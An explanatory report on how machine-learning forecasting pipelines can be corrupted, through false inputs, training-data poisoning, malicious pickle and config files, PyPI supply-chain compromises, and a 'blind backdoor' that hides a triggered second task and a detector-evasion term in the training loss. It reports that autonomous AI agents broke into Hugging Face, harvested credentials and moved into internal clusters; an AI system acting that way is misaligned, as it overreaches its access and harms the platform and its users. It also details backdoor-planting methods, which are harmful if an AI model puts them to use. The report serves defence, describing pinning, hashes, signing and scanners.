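# Malware and data-integrity threats to machine-learning forecasting software

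## How forecasting software works and where it can be corrupted

Forecasting software estimates a quantity's future value from its past values and other relevant information. Grid operators use it to predict electricity demand, weather services to predict wind and temperature, and makers of medical devices to predict a patient's blood glucose. Much of it now relies on machine learning, in which developers run a training program that fits a set of numbers, the weights, to historical records instead of writing out the rules themselves. The trained model, or forecaster, is one part of a pipeline that also includes data feeds, software libraries, training code, stored files and serving software (the programs that run the model and pass its output on).

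An attacker can corrupt a forecast through the pipeline's code or its data. Malware is code written to do something its host's owner has not agreed to. Data has integrity when nobody has changed it without authority. Malware can violate data integrity by rewriting a temperature file on a utility's server, but an attacker can also violate it without running any code, by tampering with an outdoor thermometer.

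The resulting harm takes one of three forms. The forecast may be wrong, leading the people and machines that rely on it to act on a bad number. Private data may leak, such as household meter readings in a demand forecaster's training records or medical histories in a glucose forecaster's. Or the service may stop, as in a ransomware attack, which can happen to any business and has little to do with forecasting.

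### Where machine-learning forecasts are in use

Electricity grid operators were early users of machine-learning forecasting. ISO New England, which runs the grid for most of six north-eastern US states, has forecast demand with neural networks for over 20 years, according to Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*. (A neural network is a formula built from layers of weighted sums that can fit relationships a straight line cannot.) New York's operator, NYISO, combines neural networks with ordinary regression to forecast each of its eleven zones up to 168 hours ahead. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use on the Texas grid, one for the charge held in grid batteries and one for the demand of very large customers that can adjust their consumption. Great Britain's operator, NESO, is at an earlier stage. Its *Energy Forecasting Strategy*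 (2025), a consultation draft, describes a machine-learning method for setting reserve generation that is being brought into operation and new demand models that are still in development.

Weather services followed in 2025. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its machine-learning model AIFS operationally since 25 February 2025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, 2026). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the model's medium-range errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based system for most variables. NOAA, the US weather agency, has run three AI-driven global models since December 2025, one of which combines AI with physics-based forecasts (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025).

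### Training, storing and running a forecaster

Take a utility that predicts demand from temperature alone, with the formula

L = 1,000 + 20 × max(T − 18, 0)

where L is demand in megawatts (MW) and T is the forecast temperature in °C. The term max(T − 18, 0) is the number of degrees above 18, or zero on cooler days. Up to 18 °C demand sits at 1,000 MW, and each further degree adds 20 MW as air conditioners switch on. A forecast of 30 °C is 12 degrees above the threshold, so the formula gives 1,000 + 240 = 1,240 MW.

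The numbers 1,000, 20 and 18 are this forecaster's weights. To find them, the utility gathers past hourly records of temperature and demand. The training program tries values for the weights, compares the formula's output with actual demand, and adjusts the values until the average error stops shrinking. ERCOT gives linear regression, which fits the best straight line through such points, as the simplest version of the method, and the example adds one bend to that line.

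Real forecasting models use more inputs and far more weights, but the procedure is much the same. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes it for short-term demand. Each training example pairs a run of recent inputs X (past demand, temperatures in the region and its neighbours, type of weather, weekday, hour) with the demand L that followed k hours later. The horizon k is between one hour and one day in that paper. Training the model f means searching for the weights θ that minimise the average of |f(X) − L| over all examples. In *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast* (Roberts, 2026), each of ISO New England's demand models consists of 25 neural networks, one for the day's total energy and one for each hour.

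Training happens occasionally and forecasting happens every day, often on different machines. A file called a checkpoint, which stores the model's weights, links the two. *AIFS ENS v2* (2026) is ECMWF's public description of its current ensemble model, which produces 51 forecasts from slightly different starting points and uses their spread to indicate uncertainty. The developers trained the model on reconstructed global weather for 1979–2022, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on a smaller, more recent set of analyses for 2018–2024. The work took 32 graphics processors about a week and produced a 2.55 GB checkpoint.

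To make a forecast, a user installs the required software packages, downloads data on the current state of the atmosphere, loads the checkpoint and starts the run. The model advances six hours at a time, using its own output as the input for the next step, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps from a single starting state. ECMWF's physics-based system produces that starting state. Mertes (2025) notes in *Anemoi Inference* that the software behind the model draws on different data sources for training and live running, so checking the training archive does not verify the inputs to a live forecast.

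### From sensor to decision

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides weather forecasting into five stages: data collection, assimilation (merging scattered observations into one estimate of current conditions), forecasting, analysis and dissemination. An electricity operator then uses the weather forecast as an input to its demand forecast.

In New England, demand forecasting starts with data from National Weather Service stations, which reach the grid operator through commercial vendors, according to ISO New England's *ISO-NE weather forecast improvements aid grid operations* (2023). ISO New England's written procedure, *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), describes the remaining steps. Staff check several vendors' weather forecasts for disagreement and review each vendor's accuracy over the past seven days. They then run the neural networks and a program that finds up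 to five past days with similar weather. Each model has a default weight in the final blend, and staff reduce the weight of any model that diverges from the others. They compare the result with the previous day's forecast and have a colleague review it. The forecast goes to the public website and the energy management system by 5:30 a.m., with a second version by 9:30. Staff revise it if actual demand differs from the forecast by more than 400 MW and the gap looks likely to last.

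The example utility has a simpler chain, with one weather vendor and one formula. A thermometer reading goes to a weather service, whose model predicts 30 °C for tomorrow afternoon. The vendor passes that prediction to the forecaster, which returns 1,240 MW, and the control room schedules enough power stations to cover that amount plus a margin.

Even a sound forecasting model can produce poor forecasts when its input data are wrong or have changed. ISO New England's *One factor rises above the rest when accurately predicting future energy use* (2016) reports that on 7 and 8 July 2016 a cold front left New England more than 10 degrees Fahrenheit cooler than initially forecast, and peak demand was 2,371 MW and then 3,450 MW lower than expected. No tampering was involved. In a subtler case at ECMWF, an upgrade to the physics-based system changed the starting states that AIFS reads. Clare, Hahner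 and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the older AIFS, with its weights unchanged, then made errors up to 20% larger in near-surface temperature. The new inputs were meant to be an improvement, but they differed from the ones the model had trained on, so ECMWF had to introduce a retrained version on the same day as the upgrade.

### Measuring forecast error

Forecast error is the difference between the forecast and what happened. Two averages are in common use. Mean absolute error (MAE) drops the plus and minus signs and averages the misses in the original units. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) first divides each miss by the actual value, which makes a small grid comparable with a large one. Suppose the example utility checks three hours:

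| Temperature | Forecast | Actual demand | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 1,240 MW | 1,250 MW | 10 MW | 0.8% |
| 25 °C | 1,140 MW | 1,200 MW | 60 MW | 5.0% |
| 19 °C | 1,020 MW | 1,000 MW | 20 MW | 2.0% |

The MAE is (10 + 60 + 20) / 3 = 30 MW, and the MAPE is (0.8 + 5.0 + 2.0) / 3 = 2.6%. This MAPE is realistic, since Zheng gives ISO New England's goals for its short-term demand forecast as 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August.

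Both measures can hide errors that someone causes on purpose, because they are averages. A year has 8,760 hours, so an extra miss of 200 MW in one of them raises the year's MAE by about 0.02 MW. No one would notice that in a monthly accuracy report, though the miss might come in the hour when the grid had the least spare capacity. Both measures also ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low, which matters to a grid operator.

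### What an attacker can change

Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can distort a forecast by changing either the inputs or the weights. In the example, the input is T and the weights are 1,000, 20 and 18. Their framing omits a third option, which is to add code to the serving software that overwrites the 1,240 after a sound model has computed it. An attacker can reach these targets at five main points in the pipeline, which require very different levels of access.

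An attacker probably needs the least access to corrupt the live inputs. In a false-input attack, which research papers also call evasion or false data injection, the attacker alters the data the model receives at prediction time without changing the model. This requires the ability to change data at one link: a sensor, a vendor's system, a network connection or a file. Many of those links lie outside the operator's premises. Chen and colleagues targeted temperature because operators mostly get it from external services but keep the model in-house. The number of feeds an attacker must corrupt depends on the operator. New England's staff compare several vendors, whereas NESO long bought its weather data from one supplier. NESO now says this arrangement created a "critical and single source of error", and it has begun to add other suppliers.

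An attacker needs knowledge of the model as well as access to the feed. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can calculate which small change to the input moves the forecast furthest. A black-box attacker does not know the weights and has to learn how the model responds by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. Arif and colleagues assume white-box knowledge in their attack on a weather model, which is reasonable for some operational models. ECMWF, for example, publishes the AIFS weights under an open licence, so anyone can study them, but access to the public copy does not allow anyone to change the copy that ECMWF runs.

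Poisoning means altering the training data so that the model learns something wrong. Before the next round of training, the attacker needs either write access to the archive or a way to supply records that will enter it. Some of New England's neural networks, the "fast" learners in the operator's procedure, give most weight to the past two days of demand and weather, so a falsified reading could affect the forecast within days. Bad records can also go unnoticed for a long time, even when no attacker is hiding them. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous input data, and says some could go undetected for over six months. Those were market data, not a forecaster's training set, but the same kind of organisation keeps both. ERCOT also warns that data not previously considered sensitive may need stronger protection once a machine-learning tool uses them for critical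 decisions.

Changing the weights directly requires write access to wherever the operator stores the model file, or influence over a model that the operator obtains from someone else. The second route is realistic because NOAA's staff made one of their new global models by fine-tuning a Google model, so its weights began as Google's (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). There is no sign that anything was wrong with them, but a 2.55 GB file is too large for a reader to inspect by eye, as they could with three weights.

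The training program is usually the best guarded of the five. To alter it, an attacker needs access to the operator's code repository or training machines, which in practice requires an insider, stolen credentials or malware already on the network. An attacker who succeeds controls every model the program produces from then on.

An attacker can also use the training data, the weights or the training program to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. The input pattern that activates it is called the trigger. Forecasts remain accurate when the trigger is absent, so the forecaster's MAE and MAPE can look excellent.

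Libraries are the remaining point where forecasting software can be corrupted. An attacker who controls a package that the operator installs does not need access to the operator's systems, because the operator brings the code in. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, and attackers have carried it out against real machine-learning packages. The public instructions for running an earlier ECMWF model, *AIFS ENS 1.0*, show the exposure. They list eight packages to install, six of them with an exact version number. One of the other two accepts any version from a stated release onwards and the other names no version, so for those two a user may get whatever is newest on the day. A loaded library ordinarily runs with the same permissions as the program that called it, so it can read the training data, alter the inputs or rewrite the weights. An attacker can therefore use a library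 to reach most of the other points.

A model file can raise the same problem, since some formats hold instructions as well as numbers. According to Anemoi's *Remote Checkpoints*, the framework behind AIFS can download a checkpoint by name directly from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face flags the checkpoint of one current AIFS model as unsafe. A user named geochrys pointed this out to the developers in *Unsafe Flagged Checkpoints*, and they replied that their framework cannot yet load files that contain only weights.

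## Malicious packages and model files

Operators expect to run somebody else's code when they install a library. Loading a model that somebody else trained can also run a stranger's code, even though operators expect the model to contain only numbers.

### Pickle files

Python, the usual language of machine-learning software, includes a module called pickle, which saves objects to a file and loads them back. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle saves an object by writing a small program to rebuild it. Loading the file runs that program.

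The example utility's forecaster has three weights, and a pickle file holding them would contain roughly these instructions:

1. Put the number 1,000 on a stack (a working pile of values).
2. Put 20 on the stack.
3. Put 18 on the stack.
4. Combine the top three values into one group.
5. Stop, and return the group.

Nothing in that list can do harm. But a real model's weights are stored in large tables that a numerical library has to construct, so pickle also has an instruction that fetches a function by name from an installed module, and another that calls the function with values from the stack. A legitimate file uses these two instructions to call the library's table-building function, but a malicious file can use them to call a function that starts programs or opens network connections. Pickle on its own does not distinguish between these uses.

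Pickle makes this worse by carrying out each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the rest of the file is sound. A harmful call near the beginning therefore finishes before the loader reaches the weights. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, found two models on Hugging Face that exploited this. Their first instructions opened a connection that let a remote attacker send commands to the machine. Each file broke off soon afterwards, so a victim would have seen only a model that failed to load. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI and thought the two files looked more like a trial of the method than a live campaign. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the company's report.

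PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, stores models as pickle files inside a compressed container. Its developers have since changed the default so that it loads only weights, and have added a list of approved functions as a further safeguard. The safer default helps only users whose forecasting library works with it, and developers of forecasting software have had difficulty adapting. pytorch-forecasting's *Release Notes* record a repair to weight loading in version 1.6.0 and a later fix for a persistent bug in the weights-only setting. The reply from ECMWF's developers to geochrys shows that they had not yet made their software work with the new default.

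### Safetensors and the settings file

Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file can hold only weights and one block of descriptive text in JSON, a plain notation for names and values. A program loads the file by copying the numbers into memory. For the example utility, the file would contain the numbers 1,000, 20 and 18 and a label for each. An attacker who controlled the file could change the 20 to a 10 and spoil the forecasts, but could not use the format itself to start a program.

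To load a working forecaster, software needs the weights as well as the number of layers in the network, how they connect and the form of the output. Safetensors has no dedicated place for these settings, so developers usually put them in a second file, config.json, beside the weights. Hugging Face's core libraries limit the risk from this file by accepting only simple values, such as numbers and text, and passing them to a fixed set of model types. Other libraries can process the file in riskier ways.

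### The flaw in Uni2TS

Salesforce's Moirai models, published in 2024, are general-purpose forecasters trained on a wide range of time series. Developers need a library called Uni2TS to use them. Unit 42 found that Uni2TS would run code that an attacker had written into config.json. The library works only with safetensors files, so a cautious user had good reason to think it safe.

When a user loaded a Moirai model, Hugging Face's download software fetched the weights and the settings file, read the settings and prepared to pass them to the model. One setting, which describes the probability distribution that the model outputs, is too complicated for JSON's simple values, so the Uni2TS developers had registered a converter for it. The converter passed the setting to "instantiate", a function in Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. This function takes a name and some arguments,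 finds whatever in Python has that name, and calls it with those arguments.

Hydra's function accepts the name of anything callable, including Python's built-in functions for executing text as code, though the developers expected only the names of their own model components. An attacker could name one of those built-in functions in config.json, with Python code as the argument, and the code would run as soon as anyone loaded the model, even if the weights were genuine.

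Unit 42 notified Salesforce and the other affected developers in April 2025. Salesforce released a fix on 31 July 2025 that checks each name against a list of permitted modules. The flaw, CVE-2026-22584, has a severity rating of "high". As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that exploited it.

There are no known victims, so the case shows that an attack was possible, not that one happened. An attack could have reached many users, because Salesforce's models had hundreds of thousands of downloads. An attacker would not have needed to break into Salesforce's account and could instead have published a modified Moirai, claiming it was more accurate. Modified copies are normal on Hugging Face, and other users had published their own adaptations of Salesforce's models.

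The same mistake turned up in two libraries outside forecasting, NVIDIA's NeMo and a research library called ml-flextok. In ml-flextok, the attacker could even put the harmful setting in the safetensors file's metadata. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred libraries in use by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Hydra is dangerous only when it receives a name from an untrusted file, so these libraries are not necessarily vulnerable, but the count suggests that Uni2TS was not an isolated case.

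Datasets can carry code too. Versions 0.1.1 to 0.14.4 of GluonTS, an open-source forecasting library, loaded datasets unsafely, according to Aikido's *gluonts is vulnerable to Unsafe Deserialization* (2024). The flaw, fixed in version 0.15.0, could have let a crafted dataset run code on the user's machine. Teams that are wary of downloaded models may well be less careful with public datasets, such as archives of old electricity readings.

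### PyTorch Lightning, April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a library that automates the routine parts of training a PyTorch model. Its main package, `lightning`, has over 11 million downloads a month from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which most Python users install software. On 30 April 2026 an attacker uploaded version 2.6.2 with malware in it, without needing to find a flaw. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that version 2.6.3, with the same malware, followed 13 minutes later.

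When a program imports a package, Python runs the package's opening file. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, found 19 added lines near the top of Lightning's opening file. They started a background task, which downloaded a program for running JavaScript and used it to run an 11 MB script that the attacker had scrambled to make it hard to read. The task printed nothing, and it started before Lightning's own set-up code, so it would have run even if the rest of the import had failed. A forecasting team that imported the compromised package would have run the malware even without training a model.

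The script looked for access tokens for GitHub, where developers keep their code, and npm, the JavaScript package store. It also looked for keys to Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts and the contents of those accounts' secret stores. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, says that the malware also looked for browser passwords and let attackers run any command they liked. Sonatype also describes a function that used stolen tokens to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim could edit.

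Costa reports that PyPI quarantined both versions within hours. Paganini quotes Microsoft as seeing activity on only "a small number of devices". This is only partly reassuring because Microsoft can't count machines it doesn't monitor, which may include many training servers.

The machine that trains a demand forecaster normally holds credentials for the archive of past readings and for the place where finished models are stored. Someone who steals those credentials can come back later and alter what the model learns without using malware. None of the investigators reports that anyone did this after the Lightning theft.

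The attacker almost certainly bypassed Lightning's normal release process. Costa found that the malicious files had been built with a different version of Python than the previous release. GitHub had no matching release. The normal process also publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but this time only `lightning` appeared. This evidence fits an attacker who had a valid publishing credential and uploaded the files from another machine. How the attacker obtained the credential is unknown. Lightning AI, the company behind the library, still described the cause as under investigation when it last updated its advisory on 12 May.

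OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), a public vulnerability database entry that reproduces the company's advisory, wrongly lists the affected package as `pytorch-lightning` instead of its sibling `lightning`. Costa found that `pytorch-lightning` never had a version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3. Software that checks installed packages against this entry alone would search for a release that does not exist and could miss the compromised one.

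### Forecasting libraries that use Lightning

Whether a forecasting library was exposed depends on which of the two packages it requires. `lightning` installs `pytorch-lightning` as one of its parts, but not the reverse, so libraries that require only the smaller `pytorch-lightning` package would not have brought in the malware.

PyTorch Forecasting was exposed through `lightning`, one of six core dependencies listed in its release notes, which Safety reproduces in its package database. Anyone who newly installed PyTorch Forecasting during those hours on 30 April, without pinning the version of `lightning`, could have received a malicious release. Importing PyTorch Forecasting would then probably have run the malicious code.

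The evidence for Darts, another open-source forecasting library, concerns its developers' set-up, not the package ordinary users install. On the day of the attack, a contributor complained that an optional tuning tool had switched its requirement from `pytorch-lightning` to `lightning`, which broke the installation of Darts's full development environment on some Windows machines (Good First Issue's *[BUG] Optuna-Integration no longer depends on pytorch-lightning* (2026)). This change, two steps away in the chain of requirements, had moved those developers from the unaffected package to the affected one, and they noticed only because the installation broke. Whether the attack could have affected users of GluonTS and NeuralForecast likewise depends on which of the two packages their installed version and its optional extras require.

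Some teams also use Lightning directly. The project's description, in CERN's *lightning 2.6.1*, includes time-series forecasting among its worked examples. A utility that followed this example would have had the same exposure, even with no forecasting library in its list of packages.

### elementary-data and LiteLLM

Six days before the Lightning attack, malware reached elementary-data, a tool for monitoring tables that data teams prepare with dbt, a popular program for transforming data in a warehouse. The tool needs access to the warehouse so that it can, for instance, raise an alarm when a day's meter readings fail to arrive. Snyk notes that the package connects to most major cloud data platforms, which made it an attractive target, and that it has about 280,000 downloads a week.

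Sharma (2026), in *elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR*, reconstructed the attack from the project's public logs. At 22:10 UTC on 24 April a two-day-old GitHub account with no special permissions posted a comment on an open pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The project had an automated job that copied the text of each new comment into a list of commands. The attacker had written the comment so that the job treated part of it as a command and ran it. (The maintainers' own statement, which TechRadar's *Top open source PyPI package with over 1 million downloads each month* quotes, says the attacker opened a pull request. Both accounts agree on the flaw in the automated job.)

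That job held a temporary key to the code repository. The attacker used it to create a forged change, which GitHub displayed with a "Verified" badge, and then had the project's real release system build and publish it. Version 0.23.3 was on PyPI by 22:21, less than eleven minutes after the comment. The forged change never appeared in the main branch, where a reviewer would have looked.

The malicious package contained one extra file, of a type that Python reads every time it starts. The malicious code therefore ran whenever any Python program started in the environment where the package was installed, even if the program never imported elementary-data. A forecasting job in that environment would have triggered it at its next scheduled run. The code collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to the attacker's server.

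A user reported the release at 06:18 the next morning, nearly eight hours later. The maintainers removed it within hours and published a clean version the same day. The release system had also built a container image (a ready-to-run bundle of the program and everything it needs) and labelled it "latest". Sharma points out that many teams specify an exact version of their Python packages but use whichever container image has that label.

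Attackers had compromised LiteLLM a month earlier. This library connects programs to language models and has no particular link to forecasting, but its case has the best figures. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes, during which users downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times. A smaller package, telnyx, was exposed for 3 hours 42 minutes that same week. PyPI traces both incidents to credentials exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised first. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Trivy's owner, Aqua, as explaining that it had not replaced all its credentials at once after an earlier break-in. The attacker may have used one that still worked to steal the replacements.

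Costa lists seven such compromises between 19 March and 30 April. Some researchers attribute the series to the criminal group TeamPCP, though for Lightning the claim rests on an unverified statement made in the group's name. The method was still in use in November 2026, when attackers pushed two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework package in roughly half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked to push login-stealing*).

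### Hosted models after the Hugging Face breach

Attackers can also target the site that stores the models. In July 2026, a system of autonomous AI agents, since traced to OpenAI, broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. The agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data, which let them run code on one of the company's machines. From there they collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

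In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that the agents tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the site). It had also checked its own published packages and container images and found them clean. Hugging Face published a fuller technical account later that month. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that this account identified no unauthorised code changes or packages, but warns against reading this as proof that the agents never had permission to make such changes.

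The company was similarly careful in its first statement. It said it had verified the packages and images, but for the models it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. With so many files on the site, that is probably as much as anyone could honestly say within days of an intrusion. Users who recorded a fingerprint of a model file before July can check whether that file has changed since.

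### Pins, hashes and waiting periods

That fingerprint is a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if any byte of the file changes. Hashes are one of several defences against the attacks above. The simplest is pinning, in which the operator names an exact version of each package so that the installer does not take the newest one.

PyPI concludes from its LiteLLM figures that between 40 and 50% of the package's installations had no version pin and fetched the latest release each time. The malicious versions had 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes. At its normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, the package would have roughly 258,000 installations in that time.

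A utility that pins its version of PyTorch Forecasting could still receive the newest version of `lightning`, because the installer chooses the versions of any dependencies the utility has not pinned. A lock file prevents this by listing every direct and indirect dependency with its version and hash. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed packages, does not produce a lock file because it records versions without hashes.

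A hash check shows only that a file is the same one the operator recorded earlier, so a file that was malicious from the start will pass. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that the malicious version of Lightning had a correct published hash because the attacker uploaded it to PyPI through the ordinary route. A utility that had written its lock file during the attack would have recorded the malware's hash and then confirmed it at every later installation.

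The risk is therefore greatest when packages are updated, so PyPI recommends a waiting period, or cooldown. The operator sets the installer to ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. This would have blocked the malicious releases of LiteLLM, telnyx, elementary-data and Lightning, since each was gone within about a day. A cooldown also delays genuine security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that lets urgent fixes through.

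A cooldown works only if someone else installs the package first and notices a problem. In the LiteLLM case, the first person to raise the alarm was a researcher whose machine malfunctioned after he loaded the malware. Malware that steals credentials also has to send them somewhere, which leaves traces in network logs. Code that only shifted a demand forecast by 3% on hot afternoons would not crash a machine or contact a server, so it might go unnoticed for longer than a three-day cooldown. The cooldown's good record in 2026 comes entirely from malware that was easier to notice.

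### Publishing controls and signatures

Developers can make it harder for an attacker to publish in their name. Many projects upload to PyPI with a token, a password-like string that stays valid until someone cancels it. PyPI also offers trusted publishing, in which developers name an automated process that may upload the package, and PyPI gives that process a key that soon expires. PyPI can then also host an attestation, a signed statement of which process built the package and from which version of the code.

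Lightning did not use trusted publishing. If the attacker uploaded from outside with a stolen token, as Costa's evidence suggests, trusted publishing would have eliminated the token they stole. Costa looked at seven packages from Lightning AI and found that only torchmetrics already used trusted publishing. Only one of the six that still relied on tokens was compromised, so the comparison doesn't show that trusted publishing protected torchmetrics.

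elementary-data is the harder test. There the attacker took control of the project's real release system, and trusted publishing would presumably have issued that system a valid key as usual. Trend Micro describes the result as a malicious package signed by the project's legitimate process. What might have helped is another of PyPI's recommendations, which is to make each release wait for a maintainer's approval. The forged release had a title and description of random letters, and few maintainers would have approved it.

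Model signing applies the same idea to model files. The publisher computes a hash of the files and attaches a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. After a breach like Hugging Face's, users of signed models could have checked their copies themselves, as long as the publisher didn't keep the secret key on the breached platform.

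A signature does not show that a model is harmless, since the uploader of the nullifAI files could have signed them. The signature also has to cover every file that the loading software reads. If a publisher had signed Moirai's weights but not config.json, an attacker could have exploited the Uni2TS flaw without invalidating the signature. When NOAA's staff fine-tuned Google's weather model, they changed its weights, so a signature from Google would not match the result. NOAA would have to sign the new file itself and keep a record of the one it started from.

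### Scanners and inventories

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files with Picklescan, which works mainly from a list of dangerous functions and marks a file as unsafe if it calls one of them. More Python functions can run code than anyone has listed. OSV's *Picklescan is vulnerable to RCE through missing detection when calling numpy.f2py.crackfortran.myeval* (2025) gives a December 2025 example from NumPy, the numerical library that nearly all forecasting software uses. NumPy contains an obscure function that executes text as code. The function was not on Picklescan's list, so a malicious file that called it passed as clean until version 0.0.33.

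The nullifAI files evaded detection for other reasons. Their makers had compressed them in an unusual format, which is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. The files were also broken. To test the effect of this, ReversingLabs built a pickle file that wrote a harmless text file to disk, and Picklescan raised the expected warning. When the researchers inserted a single faulty byte just before the final instruction, Picklescan reported an error but no danger, because it checked that the whole file was valid before looking for harmful calls. Python doesn't check first, so it ran the code before reaching the faulty byte. Hugging Face has since changed Picklescan to handle broken files.

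Scanning the pickle files would not have revealed the Uni2TS problem, because the harmful text would have been in a settings file. Unit 42 says Hugging Face did not mark safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe. But Hugging Face does flag the AIFS checkpoint, which ECMWF published in good faith. An operator who wants that model has to load a flagged file, and staff who do this every week will give less attention to the next flag.

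Allow lists are harder to bypass than block lists. Hydra's developers responded to Unit 42's findings by blocking a list of function names, but Unit 42 bypassed the list by reaching the same functions under other names. NVIDIA's fix for NeMo finds the component each name refers to and checks that component against an approved list. A forecaster needs to load only a small, known set of components, so an allow list causes its users little inconvenience.

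An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, records each package and version in a system, and ideally the container images and model files as well, with their hashes. When a release is reported to be malicious, the operator can search the inventory for affected machines instead of inspecting each server, although the inventory cannot stop malware from running. Finding those machines quickly matters because a thief can use stolen credentials until someone cancels them, and because some of the machines may be running forecasts that a control room relies on.

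An inventory's usefulness depends on its completeness and on the quality of the warnings the operator checks it against. An inventory that covered only Python packages would have missed elementary-data's container image. One that listed only the packages staff had chosen to install could have included PyTorch Forecasting but omitted `lightning`. Even a complete inventory could have misled someone who searched it for `pytorch-lightning`, the name in the OSV entry, because it would have listed that package at a clean version.

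## Malicious code that alters the model

The malware in the Lightning and elementary-data packages targeted credentials. Code delivered the same way could instead make a forecasting model predict wrongly, without changing the historical records or the live inputs. It could alter the training program so that training produces a corrupted model, or it could change the weights of a trained model on disk or in memory.

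### A second task hidden in the loss

The loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. For the example utility, it is the average absolute error in megawatts. After each batch of examples, the training program computes the loss and its gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. The program has no other measure of progress, so anyone who controls the loss can determine what the model learns.

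*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attack in which the attacker adds malicious code to the part of a shared library that computes the loss. The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees the victim's training data, cannot watch the code run and never obtains the finished model. The attacker knows only the general task and the likely types of model, which is about what someone who had compromised a forecasting library would know about its users.

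The malicious code lets the ordinary loss calculation go ahead and then adds a second one. It copies some of the current examples, inserts the trigger into each copy, replaces the right answers with the attacker's, and measures how far the model is from giving those answers. The training program then receives a combined loss:

ℓ_blind = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_m* + α₂ℓ_ev

Here ℓ_m is the loss on the main task, ℓ_m* is the loss on the hidden task, and ℓ_ev is an optional evasion term, which trains the model to look normal to software that searches for backdoors. The coefficients α₀, α₁ and α₂ weight the terms, are non-negative, and add up to 1.

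Suppose a demand model reads the last 24 hourly temperatures, and an attacker wants it to forecast 1,000 MW whenever those readings contain an unusual sequence, the trigger. On one hot afternoon the model predicts 1,240 MW and actual demand is 1,250 MW, so the main loss is 10. The model has not yet learned the trigger, so it also predicts 1,240 MW for the altered copy of the readings, and the hidden loss is 240. With coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined loss is 9 + 24 = 33. Training can remove the 24 only by making the model forecast 1,000 MW when the trigger is present. The three-weight formula could not learn this because it cannot recognise a sequence, but a network with thousands of weights has enough capacity to learn both tasks.

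### Choosing the coefficients

If the hidden task's coefficient is too small, the backdoor never forms. If it is too large, ordinary forecasts get worse and somebody may notice. An attacker who trained the model personally could try several values, but a blind attacker can't, and the right values depend on the data and the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the malicious code calculate them during training, with an existing method called the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA). It computes a separate gradient for each task and chooses the coefficients that minimise

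‖α₀∇ℓ_m + α₁∇ℓ_m* + α₂∇ℓ_ev‖²

where ∇ means "the gradient of" and the double bars mean length. In other words, it looks for the shortest combined gradient.

An example with two tasks shows why this balances them. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, with lengths 3 and 1, and α is the first task's coefficient. The squared length of the combination is 9α² + (1 − α)², which is smallest when α = 0.1, so the task with the steeper gradient gets a coefficient of 0.1 and the other gets 0.9. A small training step then lowers both losses by the same amount, which prevents the steeper task from dominating the update.

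Setting the coefficients with MGDA worked only modestly better than guessing them in the one direct comparison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to read two-digit numbers, with two hidden tasks that added or multiplied the digits. With MGDA, the model read 96.0% of numbers correctly and performed the hidden tasks correctly about 95% of the time. With three equal, fixed coefficients, it read 94.5% correctly and performed the hidden tasks correctly about 93 to 94% of the time. Fixed coefficients may therefore be good enough for an attack when the hidden task is simple.

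### Why the usual tests pass

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined the tests in three of the most popular PyTorch repositories at the time. The tests checked whether the loss had the right dimensions, but not whether its value was correct. Checking values is difficult because training on graphics processors (GPUs) gives slightly different results from run to run.

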